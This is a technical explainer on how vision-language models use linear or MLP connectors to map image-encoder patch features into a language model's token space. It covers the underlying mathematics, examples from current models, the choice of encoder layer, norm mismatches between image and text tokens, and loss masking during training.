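# Linear projection connectors in vision-language models: how image features are mapped into a language model's token space

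## The parts of a vision-language model and the problem the connector solves

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use such models to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and transcribe scanned pages. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides these models into a visual encoder, a language model and a connector, the mechanism that makes the encoder's output available to the language model. Developers often use an encoder and a language model that are already trained, and train only the connector from scratch. The simplest connector is a linear projection, a single matrix that multiplies each vector the encoder produces for an image. The resulting vectors enter the language model in positions that word vectors would otherwise occupy.

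It is not obvious that a linear projection should work. Understanding what the matrix has to do requires knowing what the image features and the language model's token embeddings look like.

### Text: tokens, the embedding table and the decoder

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Vocabularies have grown over the years. Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues used one with 32,000 entries in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021), while the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives 262,000 for Google DeepMind's current open models.

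Each token is identified by a number, its position in the vocabulary. The embedding table maps that number to a vector the network can compute with, called the token embedding. The table has one row per vocabulary entry, and the length of each row is the model's width. Qwen3-4B, a small open language model from Alibaba, has a width of 2,560 and a base vocabulary of 151,669 entries, according to *GroundAnything* (2026), so its table holds about 388 million numbers. Training sets all of them, and nobody assigns a meaning to any position in a row.

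The embeddings then pass through a decoder-only transformer, a stack of layers (36 in Qwen3-4B) that each do two things. Self-attention gives every position a weighted mixture of information from itself and the positions before it. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. If $t_1, \dots, t_{l-1}$ are the embeddings so far and $f_\theta$ is the transformer with weights $\theta$, the probability that the next token $y_l$ is entry $k$ is

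$$p(y_l = k \mid y_1, \dots, y_{l-1}) = \frac{\exp f_\theta(t_1, \dots, t_{l-1})_k}{\sum_j \exp f_\theta(t_1, \dots, t_{l-1})_j}.$$

To write text, the model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Pretraining adjusts the weights and the embedding table to make each token in a very large body of text more probable given the tokens before it.

The right-hand side uses the token numbers only at the very end, to label the outputs. The input to $f_\theta$ is a sequence of vectors, and the formula doesn't require them to come from the table.

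### Images: patches and contrastive pretraining

The vision encoder is usually a vision transformer. It divides the image into square patches, for example 14 by 14 pixels. An image of $H$ by $W$ pixels has $HW/P^2$ patches of side $P$, so a 336-by-336 image has 576 patches of side 14. With three colour values per pixel, each 14-pixel patch is a list of 588 numbers. A learned matrix converts this list into a vector, and the encoder adds information about the patch's position in the image. In the transformer layers that follow, each patch's vector can take in information from every other patch, since the patches have no reading order. The output is still one vector per patch, but the vector for a patch that shows a dog's ear can carry information about the whole dog.

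Vision encoders are small compared with language models. Xiao's survey of more than 70 systems, *Vision Encoders in Vision-Language Models*, reports that common encoders have 300 to 600 million parameters. In an extreme case, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists a 401-million-parameter encoder in a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

What the patch vectors contain depends on how the encoder learned. The most common method is contrastive pretraining, which OpenAI's CLIP established in 2021 with 400 million pairs of images and accompanying texts. CLIP trains two networks together, one for images and one for text. For a batch of $B$ pairs, the first network turns image $i$ into a vector $x_i$ of length one, and the second does the same for its caption, giving $y_i$. The dot product $x_i \cdot y_j$ measures how well image $i$ matches caption $j$. Training minimises

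$$-\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{\tau x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{\tau x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{\tau x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{\tau x_j\cdot y_i}}\right],$$

where $\tau$ is a learned scale. The first term rewards the networks for picking the right caption for an image out of all the captions in the batch, and the second for picking the right image for a caption. SigLIP, a later method from Google, replaces this contest with a separate yes-or-no judgement on every image-caption pair, which makes training at large batch sizes more stable.

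An encoder trained this way learns to represent whatever distinguishes one caption from another, such as the objects in a picture, the setting or the activity. The training does less to make it record details that captions rarely mention, such as the exact number of chairs or which cup is further left. The loss also acts on one vector for the whole image, so it only indirectly shapes the patch vectors that a connector normally takes as input. Xiao lists weak spatial detail among CLIP's known limits, and SigLIP 2, the 2025 successor to SigLIP, adds training objectives to address it.

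Some exposure to language seems to help the vision encoder. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) compares two encoders of 300 million parameters each, a language-aligned one and DINOv3, which learns from images alone. DINOv3 is strong on purely visual tasks, but the combined model converged slowly with it. An encoder can also get exposure to language without contrastive training. Kimi K3's encoder started from random weights and learned jointly with the language model by next-token prediction, according to the model card for *MoonViT V2*.

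### Why the vectors do not fit

A developer who wants to connect a downloaded image encoder to a downloaded language model first has to deal with vectors of different lengths. The Kimi K3 encoder produces vectors of 1,024 numbers, while Qwen3-4B takes vectors of 2,560 and Kimi K3's own language model takes vectors of 7,168. The numbers also mean different things in the two networks, so padding the shorter vectors with zeros would make the lengths match but the result would still be useless.

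The CLIP loss depends on the image and caption vectors only through their dot products. Rotating all the vectors in the same way changes almost every individual number but leaves every dot product, and therefore the loss, the same. The content is in the relations among the vectors, and the axes along which a network stores it are an arbitrary result of its training run.

CLIP was trained to align images with the output of its own text network, which the vision-language model usually discards. The language model's embedding table was not part of that training.

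Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, measured how far apart two embedding spaces can be, even when both belong to language models. They took 95,369 tokens that the Kimi and Qwen3 vocabularies share and fitted the affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) that best converts the Kimi embeddings into the Qwen3 ones. On held-out tokens the relative squared error was between 0.77 and 0.89, where 0 is a perfect conversion and 1 is the error from predicting a vector of zeros for every token. The best affine map therefore recovered only a modest part of the Qwen3 embeddings. There is little reason to expect an image encoder's features to match a language model's embeddings more closely by chance.

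This does not necessarily rule out a linear connector, because the connector has a different task. It has to produce vectors from which the language model generates the right text. It does not have to reproduce the embedding of any particular word, and many other vectors might work.

### Soft prompts

Work on text alone had already shown that such vectors exist. In prefix tuning and prompt tuning, researchers freeze a language model, so that training does not change its weights, and give it a few extra vectors alongside the ordinary text. They then adjust these vectors by gradient descent until the model performs a task such as summarising. The resulting vectors, called a soft prompt, work like a written instruction but need not correspond to any words.

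This is possible because the transformer is a continuous function of its inputs. The 151,669 rows of Qwen3-4B's embedding table are isolated points in a 2,560-dimensional space, but the network can compute an output for any point in that space. The function is also differentiable, so one can calculate how a small change to an input vector would alter the probability of the desired text, and move the vector accordingly. An arbitrary vector won't necessarily be useful, but training can search the whole space, not just the vocabulary.

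An ordinary soft prompt is the same for every input, but a connector computes a new one from each image. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues proposed this approach and described their method as a kind of "image-conditional prefix tuning".

### How the approach developed

Their system, Frozen (2021), trained an image encoder from scratch and mapped its output linearly to two vectors at the front of a frozen language model's input. In 2022 Merullo and colleagues introduced LiMBeR, which also froze the image encoder, this time a pretrained one, and trained only a linear map between the two models. The design became popular with LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. They used one trainable matrix to map CLIP patch features into the input of the chat model Vicuna. They first trained only the matrix, then trained Vicuna too. They chose the matrix partly because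 it took little compute and let them try out training data quickly, and left more elaborate designs for later. Within months, LLaVA-1.5 replaced it with a two-layer MLP. *Connector-S*, a survey by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), covers later designs, including modules that compress the image into fewer vectors or route it through several specialised sub-networks. Researchers have also returned to frozen language models at a much larger scale. In October 2026 Lee and colleagues attached an encoder to the 743-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 by training only an MLP of 50 million parameters.

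There are two main alternatives to placing projected features in the input sequence. Flamingo (2022) and Llama 3.2-Vision (2024) add cross-attention layers to the language model, which let text positions draw on image features without putting those features in the text sequence. Chameleon and Emu3 (both 2024) convert the image into discrete codes that the model treats as additional vocabulary entries. *Spatial Token Interleaving and Two-Pass BP Decoding for Semantic Image Transmission* (2026) explains that Emu3's tokenizer replaces each image feature with the nearest of 16,384 stored vectors and keeps only that vector's index.

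### Connectors in current open models

Most open models from 2025 and 2026 whose documentation names a connector use an MLP. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, describes a two-layer MLP, carried over from Qwen2.5-VL, that merges each 2-by-2 block of patch features into one image token. Moonshot AI chose an MLP for the model in the *Kimi-VL Technical Report* (2025) and for Kimi K3. Lockwood's *kimi k2.5* reports that Kimi K2.5 uses one too. The document-transcription model *LightOnOCR* (2026) connects a Mistral encoder to a Qwen3 decoder with a two-layer MLP that starts from random weights.

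*GroundAnything* gives the full specification of the connector between its Kimi K3 encoder and its language model, which uses the Qwen3-4B architecture. The connector normalises each patch vector of 1,024 numbers and joins four neighbouring vectors into one of 4,096. It multiplies this vector by a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix to produce the 2,560 numbers the language model requires, and normalises the result. The connector has 27.3 million parameters, less than one per cent of the language model's size.

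Qwen3-VL has an additional route for image information, a variant of a technique called DeepStack. Separate mergers take features from three depths of the encoder, and the model adds their outputs to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers. IBM's Granite models also add image features at several layers, as *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. The STEP3-VL team tested the technique and left it out. Qwen may have since dropped it too, as *ReLoop-UME* (2026) lists the extra injection for Qwen3-VL but not for the newer Qwen3.5. That paper's table calls for some caution, though, because it gives different layers from the Qwen team's own report.

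Google's Gemma 3 (2025) still uses a plain linear projection. Its SigLIP encoder divides an 896-by-896 image into 4,096 patches, and average pooling reduces their vectors to 256. A single linear projection then maps these 256 vectors to the language model's width, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). For most sizes of Gemma 4, the technical report describes a frozen encoder followed by pooling but does not specify the form of the connector.

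The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no vision encoder. A single matrix multiplication, with 35 million parameters, maps raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels to the language model's width, and the model then adds position information before a normalisation layer. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) reports evidence that the language model's early-to-middle layers act as an implicit encoder, and that the output depends strongly on the vectors at image positions through layer 22. This suggests that the matrix alone does not replace an encoder. Google DeepMind trained the 12B model from scratch on this design, so its layers could learn to process raw patches. A language model pretrained only on text has not learned to do this, so a linear projection into it has to start from features that an encoder has already extracted.

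## Computing the projection: from patch features to image tokens

### One patch, then a whole image

A linear projection takes the feature vector of one patch and returns one vector of the language model's width. Let $m$ be the length of the encoder's vectors and $d$ the width of the language model. For a patch with feature vector $z$, the projection is

$$h = Wz + b,$$

where $z$ has $m$ entries, $W$ is a matrix with $d$ rows and $m$ columns, and $h$ and the constant vector $b$, called the bias, have $d$ entries each. The result $h$ is an image token, one of the vectors that enter the language model in place of token embeddings. Training sets the numbers in $W$ and $b$, and the model then uses the same numbers for every patch of every image. Some connectors leave out the bias.

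Here is a small case with $m=3$, $d=4$ and no bias:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&2\\0&1&0\\1&1&0\\0&2&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad z=\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each entry of $h$ is the dot product of one row of $W$ with $z$. The first is $1\cdot 2+0\cdot(-1)+2\cdot 1=4$. The second is $-1$, the third is $2-1=1$, and the fourth is $-2-2=-4$, so $h=(4,-1,1,-4)$.

Another way to calculate $h$ is to take twice the first column, subtract the second, and add the third. Each column is a direction in the language model's space that corresponds to one coordinate of the encoder feature, and the entries of $z$ are the weights in the sum.

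For an image with $N$ patches, the feature vectors become the columns of a matrix $Z$ with $m$ rows and $N$ columns. The image tokens are then the columns of

$$H = WZ,$$

which has $d$ rows and $N$ columns. If there is a bias, the model adds it to every column. Liu and colleagues write LLaVA's projection in this form. Program code usually stores each patch as a row, as does *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), where the image tokens form a matrix with $N$ rows and $d$ columns. The numbers are the same.

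### How large the matrix is

LLaVA's encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, cuts a 224-by-224 image into 16 rows of 16 patches and produces 256 vectors of 1,024 numbers, one for each patch. Vicuna-7B, a language model used in LLaVA, uses token vectors of 4,096 numbers. So $Z$ is 1,024 by 256, $W$ is 4,096 by 1,024, and $H$ is 4,096 by 256. $W$ has 4,194,304 weights, and a bias would add 4,096 more parameters.

These counts don't depend on the size of the image, because all patches share the matrix. *PaliGemma* (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google model with versions for images of 224, 448 and 896 pixels a side. These versions produce 256, 1,024 and 4,096 image tokens respectively, but in each one the matrix converts SigLIP vectors of 1,152 numbers into the vectors of 2,048 that the language model Gemma-2B requires.

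The linear projections in the table below are tiny compared with their language models. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) connected several encoders to the language model GPT-J. The encoders included a version of CLIP with unusually wide features and BEIT, which was trained on images alone. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, a controlled study at Meta, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used a linear projection with language models of two sizes in the main comparisons.

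| Model | Feature width $m$ | Language model width $d$ | Weights in $W$ | Language model parameters | $W$ as a share of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with Vicuna-7B | 1,024 | 4,096 | 4,194,304 | 7 billion | 0.06% |
| LiMBeR with CLIP | 3,072 | 4,096 | 12,582,912 | 6 billion | 0.21% |
| LiMBeR with BEIT | 1,024 | 4,096 | 4,194,304 | 6 billion | 0.07% |
| PaliGemma | 1,152 | 2,048 | 2,359,296 | about 2 billion | 0.1% |
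| Brown and colleagues, smaller model | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2,097,152 | 1.72 billion | 0.12% |
| Brown and colleagues, larger model | 1,024 | 2,560 | 2,621,440 | 4.02 billion | 0.07% |

An MLP connector is several times larger than a single linear layer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) used one with two linear layers for LLaVA-1.5 in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. With the widths of CLIP and Vicuna-7B, the first layer again has 4,194,304 weights. The second maps 4,096 numbers to 4,096 and has 16,777,216 weights, so the total is about 21 million, or 0.3% of the language model. The share is higher when the language model is small. The connector of *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), a Spanish-language model for cybersecurity, has 13.1 million parameters, 1.3% of the decoder's 1.04 billion.

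Even so, the difference has little effect on the compute needed to run the model. Projecting a patch takes one multiplication per weight, or about 1.07 billion in total for LLaVA's 256 patches. The language model also does roughly one multiplication per weight at every position, and it has more than a thousand times as many weights.

### Which encoder layer supplies the features

CLIP ViT-L/14 has 24 layers, and each outputs a vector for every patch, so a developer must choose which layer's vectors to use as $z$. The encoder also carries one extra vector, the class token, through all the layers. CLIP computes a single vector for the whole image from the class token's final state, using a separate matrix that reduces 1,024 numbers to 768.

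LLaVA-style models usually take the patch vectors from layer 23, the second-to-last layer, and discard the class token. Hugging Face's *LLaVa* (2023) lists these as the default settings for LLaVA-1.5 in a widely used code library.

CLIP's structure suggests a reason to skip its last layer. In layer 24, the class token gathers information from the patch vectors that layer 23 produced. Layer 24 also computes new patch vectors, but CLIP's loss does not depend on them, so training did not directly optimize them. SigLIP, by contrast, pools the patch vectors of its last layer to form the image vector. PaliGemma accordingly uses SigLIP's final output.

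Liu and colleagues compared features from the last two layers of LLaVA's image encoder on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. LLaVA answered 90.92% of the questions correctly with features from the second-to-last layer and 89.96% with features from the last. Liu and colleagues suggested that the last layer mainly represents global and abstract properties, while the one before it retains more local detail. A gap of one point is weak evidence for this, particularly since many ScienceQA questions have no image.

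Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs*, tested the choice of layer much more thoroughly, training a separate model on each of CLIP's 24 layers with a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in images, the score was 8.0 with layer 1, 31.4 with layer 18, 33.7 with layer 23 and 30.6 with layer 24. On CVBench, which tests spatial relations and depth, the score was 47.3 with layer 18 and 44.3 with layer 23. They concluded that the penultimate layer (layer 23) is the best default among the deep layers, but that earlier layers often do better at counting and locating objects.

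The small differences in these results may be noise. On GQA, a test of questions about everyday scenes, layers 18 to 22 scored 54.4, 48.3, 54.8, 49.5 and 54.5. There is no obvious reason for layers 19 and 21 to hold so much less information than their neighbours, and a bad training run seems at least as likely an explanation. *Instruction-Guided Fusion of Multi-Layer Visual Features in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares five layers in a LLaVA-1.5 model and gets partly different results, with layer 18 best for charts and text in images and layer 23 best for spatial tasks. Both studies support layer 23 as a general default, but the evidence on which layer suits which task is less consistent.

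A developer can also combine features from several layers. If $z$ concatenates the vectors from three layers, $W$ has three times as many columns, and the projection applies a separate linear map to each layer's vector and sums the results. Chen and colleagues combined shallow, middle and deep features with a single additional linear layer and improved results on nine of ten datasets.

### What linearity implies

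**The projection handles each patch separately.** Column $i$ of $H$ depends only on column $i$ of $Z$, so shuffling the columns of $Z$ shuffles the image tokens in the same way and changes nothing else. The projection therefore cannot count the chairs in a room or determine which of two cups is further left. Either the encoder must already have put this information into individual patch vectors, or the language model has to work it out from several image tokens. The same restriction applies to an MLP connector that processes one patch at a time.

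Models such as Gemma 3 average patch vectors before projecting them. Because the projection is linear, projecting first and averaging afterwards would give the same tokens, but in Gemma 3 the projection would take 16 times as much computation.

**The outputs fill only part of the space.** Every output is the bias plus a weighted sum of the $m$ columns of $W$, so the outputs lie in an affine subspace, a flat region that need not pass through the origin, with at most $m$ dimensions. In the toy case it has three dimensions out of four, and every output satisfies $h_1-h_2-h_3+h_4=0$. The vector $(4,-1,1,-4)$ satisfies this equation, but $(1,0,0,0)$ does not, so no $z$ can produce it. LLaVA's image tokens occupy at most 1,024 of Vicuna-7B's 4,096 dimensions. An MLP also starts from $m$ numbers, but its nonlinearity can bend the set of outputs into the other dimensions.

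Despite this limit, the projection loses no information if the columns of $W$ are linearly independent, because $z$ can then be recovered exactly from $h$. In the toy case, $z_2=h_2=-1$, $z_1=h_3-h_2=2$, and $z_3=(h_1-z_1)/2=1$. The projection must lose information only when $z$ has more dimensions than $h$, as can happen after a connector joins several patches into one. Even when no information is lost, the language model may not be able to use everything in $h$.

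**Two linear maps in a row are equivalent to one.** If a second layer follows the first with nothing in between, then

$$W_2(W_1z+b_1)+b_2=(W_2W_1)z+(W_2b_1+b_2),$$

which is again a matrix times $z$ plus a constant. Without its nonlinear function, the 21-million-weight connector could compute nothing that the 4-million-weight one cannot. The extra layer might still change how training proceeds, but it would not add to the functions that the connector can represent.

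**The first attention layer also combines with the projection into one matrix.** Most current language models normalise each vector before attention, typically with RMSNorm. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, give its formula, which one can write as

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)=\frac{Gh}{r(h)},\qquad r(h)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\lVert h\rVert^2+\epsilon},$$

where $G$ is a diagonal matrix of learned factors, $\lVert h\rVert$ is the length of $h$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Attention then multiplies the normalised vector by three matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. It compares queries with keys to determine how much each position contributes to another, and the values are what the positions contribute. For an image token, the key is

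$$W_K\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Wz+b)=\frac{1}{r(h)}\big(W_KGW\,z+W_KG\,b\big).$$

The product $W_KGW$ is a single matrix applied directly to the encoder feature, and the same holds for the query and the value. Apart from the constant term and the division by $r(h)$, the first attention layer therefore works as if it had its own linear connection to the encoder.

If the language model is frozen, $W_K$ and $G$ keep the values they learned from text. Training can then only adjust $W$ and $b$ so that these fixed matrices, and all later layers, produce useful output from the image. A linear connector also leaves nearly all further nonlinear processing to the language model, whose layers learned to process text.

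**An image token need not match any word.** As with soft prompts, training does not reward a match, and linearity limits how many exact matches are possible. Vicuna's vocabulary has 32,000 entries, but unless their embeddings line up in special ways, a 1,024-dimensional subspace can contain at most 1,025 of them. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports that image tokens in three LLaVA-type models are nearly at right angles to the word embeddings.

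### Why the length of the output matters

The length, or norm, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the toy output it is $\sqrt{34}$, or about 5.8. The length of an image token depends on both the projection's parameters and the patch feature. Multiplying $W$ and $b$ by ten makes every image token ten times as long. Without a bias, doubling every entry of a patch feature also doubles the length of its token.

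In practice, image tokens have much larger norms than text tokens. Li and colleagues measured an average norm of 29 for CLIP's patch vectors and 72 for SigLIP's, compared with 0.8 to 1.4 for the token embeddings of three common language models. The connectors they examined, mostly MLPs, did not remove the gap. The average norms of image tokens and text embeddings were 40 and 1.08 in LLaVA-1.5, and 57 and 0.86 in Qwen2.5-VL. The gap was smaller in Kimi-VL, at 4.8 and 0.85. *LatentLens* (2026) reports that image tokens often had norms 10 to 100 times those of text tokens in all nine combinations of three encoders and three language models. The image tokens' norms were about 100 times smaller with OLMo than with LLaMA3 or Qwen2, so they depend on the language model as well as the encoder.

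Most language models, including the one in *VectraYX-Vision-1B*, apply RMSNorm before attention. Dividing by $r(h)$ removes a vector's overall length, so an image token of norm 40 and a copy of it with norm 1 give practically the same keys, queries and values. Such long vectors therefore don't overwhelm the first attention layer, although *VectraYX-Vision-1B* gives that risk as the reason for normalising its connector's output.

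The length matters after that, when the layer adds its result to the original vector. This sum uses the unnormalised $h$:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)),$$

where the attention term also draws on the other positions. Suppose the layer adds a vector of length 1 at a right angle to $h$. If $h$ has norm 1, its direction turns by 45 degrees. If $h$ has norm 40, it turns by only 1.4 degrees. Since later layers again normalise the vector, its direction is most of what they have to work with. A long image token therefore changes slowly from layer to layer, which Li and colleagues call "representational inertia". They argue that this makes it harder for the language model to bring related image and text vectors into agreement.

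Their measurements partly support the argument. Image tokens changed direction more slowly than text tokens in the models they examined, and the difference was larger in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, where the norms were furthest apart. However, Ovis 2.5 builds its image tokens from a table of learned visual embeddings. Its image tokens had a norm of 64, compared with 1.4 for text tokens, yet both kinds changed at about the same rate. A large norm alone does not seem enough to cause the problem.

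A more direct test is to change the norm and retrain. Li and colleagues added a normalisation layer after the connector of a LLaVA-1.5-style model and set its initial scale to match the average text embedding. With Llama-3.2-3B as the language model, the average score over their benchmarks rose from 59.0 to 62.0. The largest gain was on MMLU, a text-only test of general knowledge, from 45.2 to 53.2. Because MMLU contains no images, this gain must come from a difference in how training changed the language model's own weights. With Qwen2.5-7B, the score on MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, fell from 76.8 to 75.6. They attributed this to the small scale factor, around 0.01, which also shrinks the training signal reaching the connector. When they compensated for the shrinkage, the score rose to 77.7. Matching the norms can help, but the benefit depends heavily on the language model.

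Adding a standard normalisation layer is not enough to match the norms. Its scale factor normally starts at one, which gives each vector a norm of about $\sqrt{d}$. For a width of 4,096 that is 64, more than the norm of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens without the layer. Training may not correct this. When Li and colleagues tried such a layer, the average factor had only fallen from 1 to 0.96 by the end of the first stage. In their models without an encoder, Brown and colleagues normalise the projected patches and multiply them by a learned number that starts at 0.1, which gives an initial norm of about 4.5 at a width of 2,048. PaliGemma's projection starts with all its weights at zero, so the scale of its image tokens comes entirely from training.

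## Image tokens in next-token prediction: the sequence, the masks and the loss

### Assembling the input

Image tokens and token embeddings have the same width, so the software can join them into one sequence.

A chat model receives a conversation in a fixed pattern of role labels and separators called a chat template. Current code marks the image's place in this template with a placeholder token. The documentation for vLLM, a program for running language models, gives an example prompt for LLaVA-1.5 that contains a user label, the placeholder, the question "What's the content of the image?" and an assistant label. The tokenizer turns this prompt into 22 numbers, including 32000 for the image. Vicuna's vocabulary runs from 0 to 31999, so 32000 is the first number outside it.

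The encoder will supply 576 vectors for this image, so the software repeats the placeholder 576 times, which lengthens the sequence to 597 positions. It looks up embeddings for the 21 text tokens as usual and writes the 576 image tokens over the placeholder positions, in order, so the placeholder's own embedding never reaches the first layer. Hugging Face's library raises an error if the number of placeholders differs from the number of image vectors, which can happen when a length limit cuts off part of the expanded prompt.

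Earlier LLaVA code, copied in Hugging Face's *llava arch*, keeps a single placeholder. It splits the text at the placeholder, embeds the pieces separately and inserts the image tokens between them, which produces the same sequence.

Some models also mark where the image starts and ends in the sequence. Qwen2-VL puts one special token before the image and another after it (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), so a 224-by-224 image takes 66 positions, 64 of them for image tokens. PaliGemma omits such markers because its image always comes first and has the same number of tokens. During LLaVA's training, the image came before or after the first question at random.

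### A distribution over the answer, given the image

Liu and colleagues write the probability that LLaVA assigns to an answer as

$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_{\text{instruct}}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(x_i \mid X_v, X_{\text{instruct},<i}, X_{a,<i}).$$

Here $X_v$ is the image, $X_{\text{instruct}}$ the user's instructions and $X_a$ the answer, which has $L$ tokens. The answer token that the model is currently predicting is $x_i$. The instruction and answer tokens before it, including those from earlier turns of the conversation, are $X_{\text{instruct},<i}$ and $X_{a,<i}$. The trainable parameters $\theta$ are the matrix $W$ alone in LLaVA's first training stage, and both $W$ and the language model's weights in the second.

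The product is the ordinary chain rule of probability. The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Each factor comes from the softmax formula for text, with image tokens among the inputs. For one image followed by one question of $n$ tokens,

$$p(x_i = k \mid \dots) = \frac{\exp f(h_1,\dots,h_N,t_1,\dots,t_{n+i-1})_k}{\sum_{k'} \exp f(h_1,\dots,h_N,t_1,\dots,t_{n+i-1})_{k'}},$$

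where $h_1,\dots,h_N$ are the image tokens, $t_1,\dots,t_{n+i-1}$ are the embeddings of the question and of the answer so far, and $f$ is the transformer.

The image appears only to the right of the bar, as something the model conditions on. A full account of images and text together would be

$$p(\text{image}, \text{text}) = p(\text{image})\; p(\text{text} \mid \text{image}),$$

and the model supplies only the second factor. It assigns no probability to the image, so it cannot generate one or calculate which of two images is more typical. A strange or manipulated image therefore does not show up as an improbable input, which matters for safety.

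The output layer could not compute the missing factor for an image token anyway, because the softmax assigns probabilities only to vocabulary entries, and an image token is a continuous vector with no entry in the vocabulary.

The transformer still has to process the image positions in its layers, because later positions use their keys and values. It can also convert the final vectors at these positions into logits, but nothing uses them. Hugging Face's code calculates logits for every position by default, which means about 18 million unused scores for 576 image tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000. An optional setting restricts the calculation to the positions that need it.

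The last image position can be an exception. Each position's output predicts the next token, so when text directly follows the image, the last image token's output predicts the first text token. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues trained Frozen on captions this way, and the model predicted the first word of each caption from that output.

### Which positions count towards the loss

During training, a loss mask determines which tokens the model has to predict. Suppose an image gives 256 tokens, the question has 12 and the answer has three, including a final token that marks its end. In Hugging Face's code, every position has a label, and the loss skips those labelled −100.

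| Positions | Content | Label | Counts towards the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–256 | image tokens | −100 | no |
| 257–268 | question | −100 | no |
| 269–271 | answer | the correct token's number | yes |

Only 3 of the 271 positions are targets. Because each output is a prediction of the next token, the three predictions come from positions 268, 269 and 270. If the model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the mean loss is

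$$\ell = -\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\ln 0.5 + \ln 0.8 + \ln 0.9\right) = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.693 + 0.223 + 0.105) \approx 0.34.$$

The probability of the whole answer is $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.36$. The other 268 positions affect the loss only by influencing these three predictions.

The loss has to leave out the image positions, but it could include the question, which consists of ordinary tokens that the model could learn to predict. That would give 15 targets here. Beyer and colleagues tested this for PaliGemma, reasoning that guessing the question might provide extra learning signal, but average performance after fine-tuning on individual tasks was clearly lower than with a loss on the answer alone. LLaVA likewise computes the loss only on the assistant's answers and the tokens that end them.

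It is easy to leave the question tokens in the loss by mistake. In the forum thread *Masking the user prompt/question for LLaVA loss computation*, a developer reports that Hugging Face's LLaVA code excluded the image positions from the loss but still counted the question tokens. Anyone who wants an answer-only loss has to mask the question tokens in the labels too.

Developers must also decide how to average the loss over examples of different lengths. If they average within each example first, a three-token answer counts as much as a 300-token one. If they weight every token equally, the longer answer has 100 times the weight. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, Alibaba moved from a per-sample loss to a "square-root-normalized per-token loss" to balance text and multimodal data better. If this means dividing each example's total loss by the square root of its number of targets,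 the longer answer has ten times the weight.

### How errors on text train the projection

The loss involves only text, yet it has to determine the millions of numbers in $W$. It does so through the image tokens. Let

$$g_j = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_j}$$

be the gradient at image token $j$. It has $d$ entries, which give the rate at which the loss would change if one changed each entry of $h_j$. As Tsimpoukelli and colleagues point out, every vector in the visual prefix receives such a gradient even when the language model is frozen.

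Entry $r$ of image token $j$ is $h_{j,r} = \sum_c W_{rc}\, z_{j,c} + b_r$, where $z_j$ is the feature vector of patch $j$. The number $W_{rc}$ therefore affects the loss only through entry $r$ of the image tokens, and its effect on $h_{j,r}$ is proportional to $z_{j,c}$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{rc}} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} g_{j,r}\, z_{j,c},$$

or, for the whole matrix and the bias,

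$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j\, z_j^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j.$$

Each term $g_j z_j^\top$ is a $d \times m$ matrix, the same shape as $W$. There is one term for each image position, and the terms are summed because all patches share $W$.

A step of gradient descent subtracts a small multiple $\eta$ of this gradient from $W$. The resulting change in the image token of any patch $k$, leaving the bias aside, is

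$$\Delta h_k = -\eta \sum_{j=1}^{N} (z_j^\top z_k)\, g_j.$$

The dot product $z_j^\top z_k$ is large when two patches have similar features. A gradient step that changes the token of one patch of fur therefore makes a similar change to the tokens of other patches with fur-like features, including patches in images outside the training data. This is how a matrix trained on a limited set of captions can be useful for new images.

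The vectors $g_j$ themselves start from errors in the predicted text. Let $s_i$ be the logits for answer token $i$, $p_i$ the probabilities that the softmax computes from them, and $e_i$ a vector with a 1 at the correct token and zeros elsewhere. The derivative of $-\ln p_i(x_i)$ with respect to the logits is $p_i - e_i$, so for $L$ targets

$$g_j = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \left(\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial h_j}\right)^{\!\top} (p_i - e_i).$$

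In the example, the entries of $p_i - e_i$ for the correct tokens are −0.5, −0.2 and −0.1. The first answer token, which the model predicted worst, has the largest error. The image has no error term because the model did not predict it.

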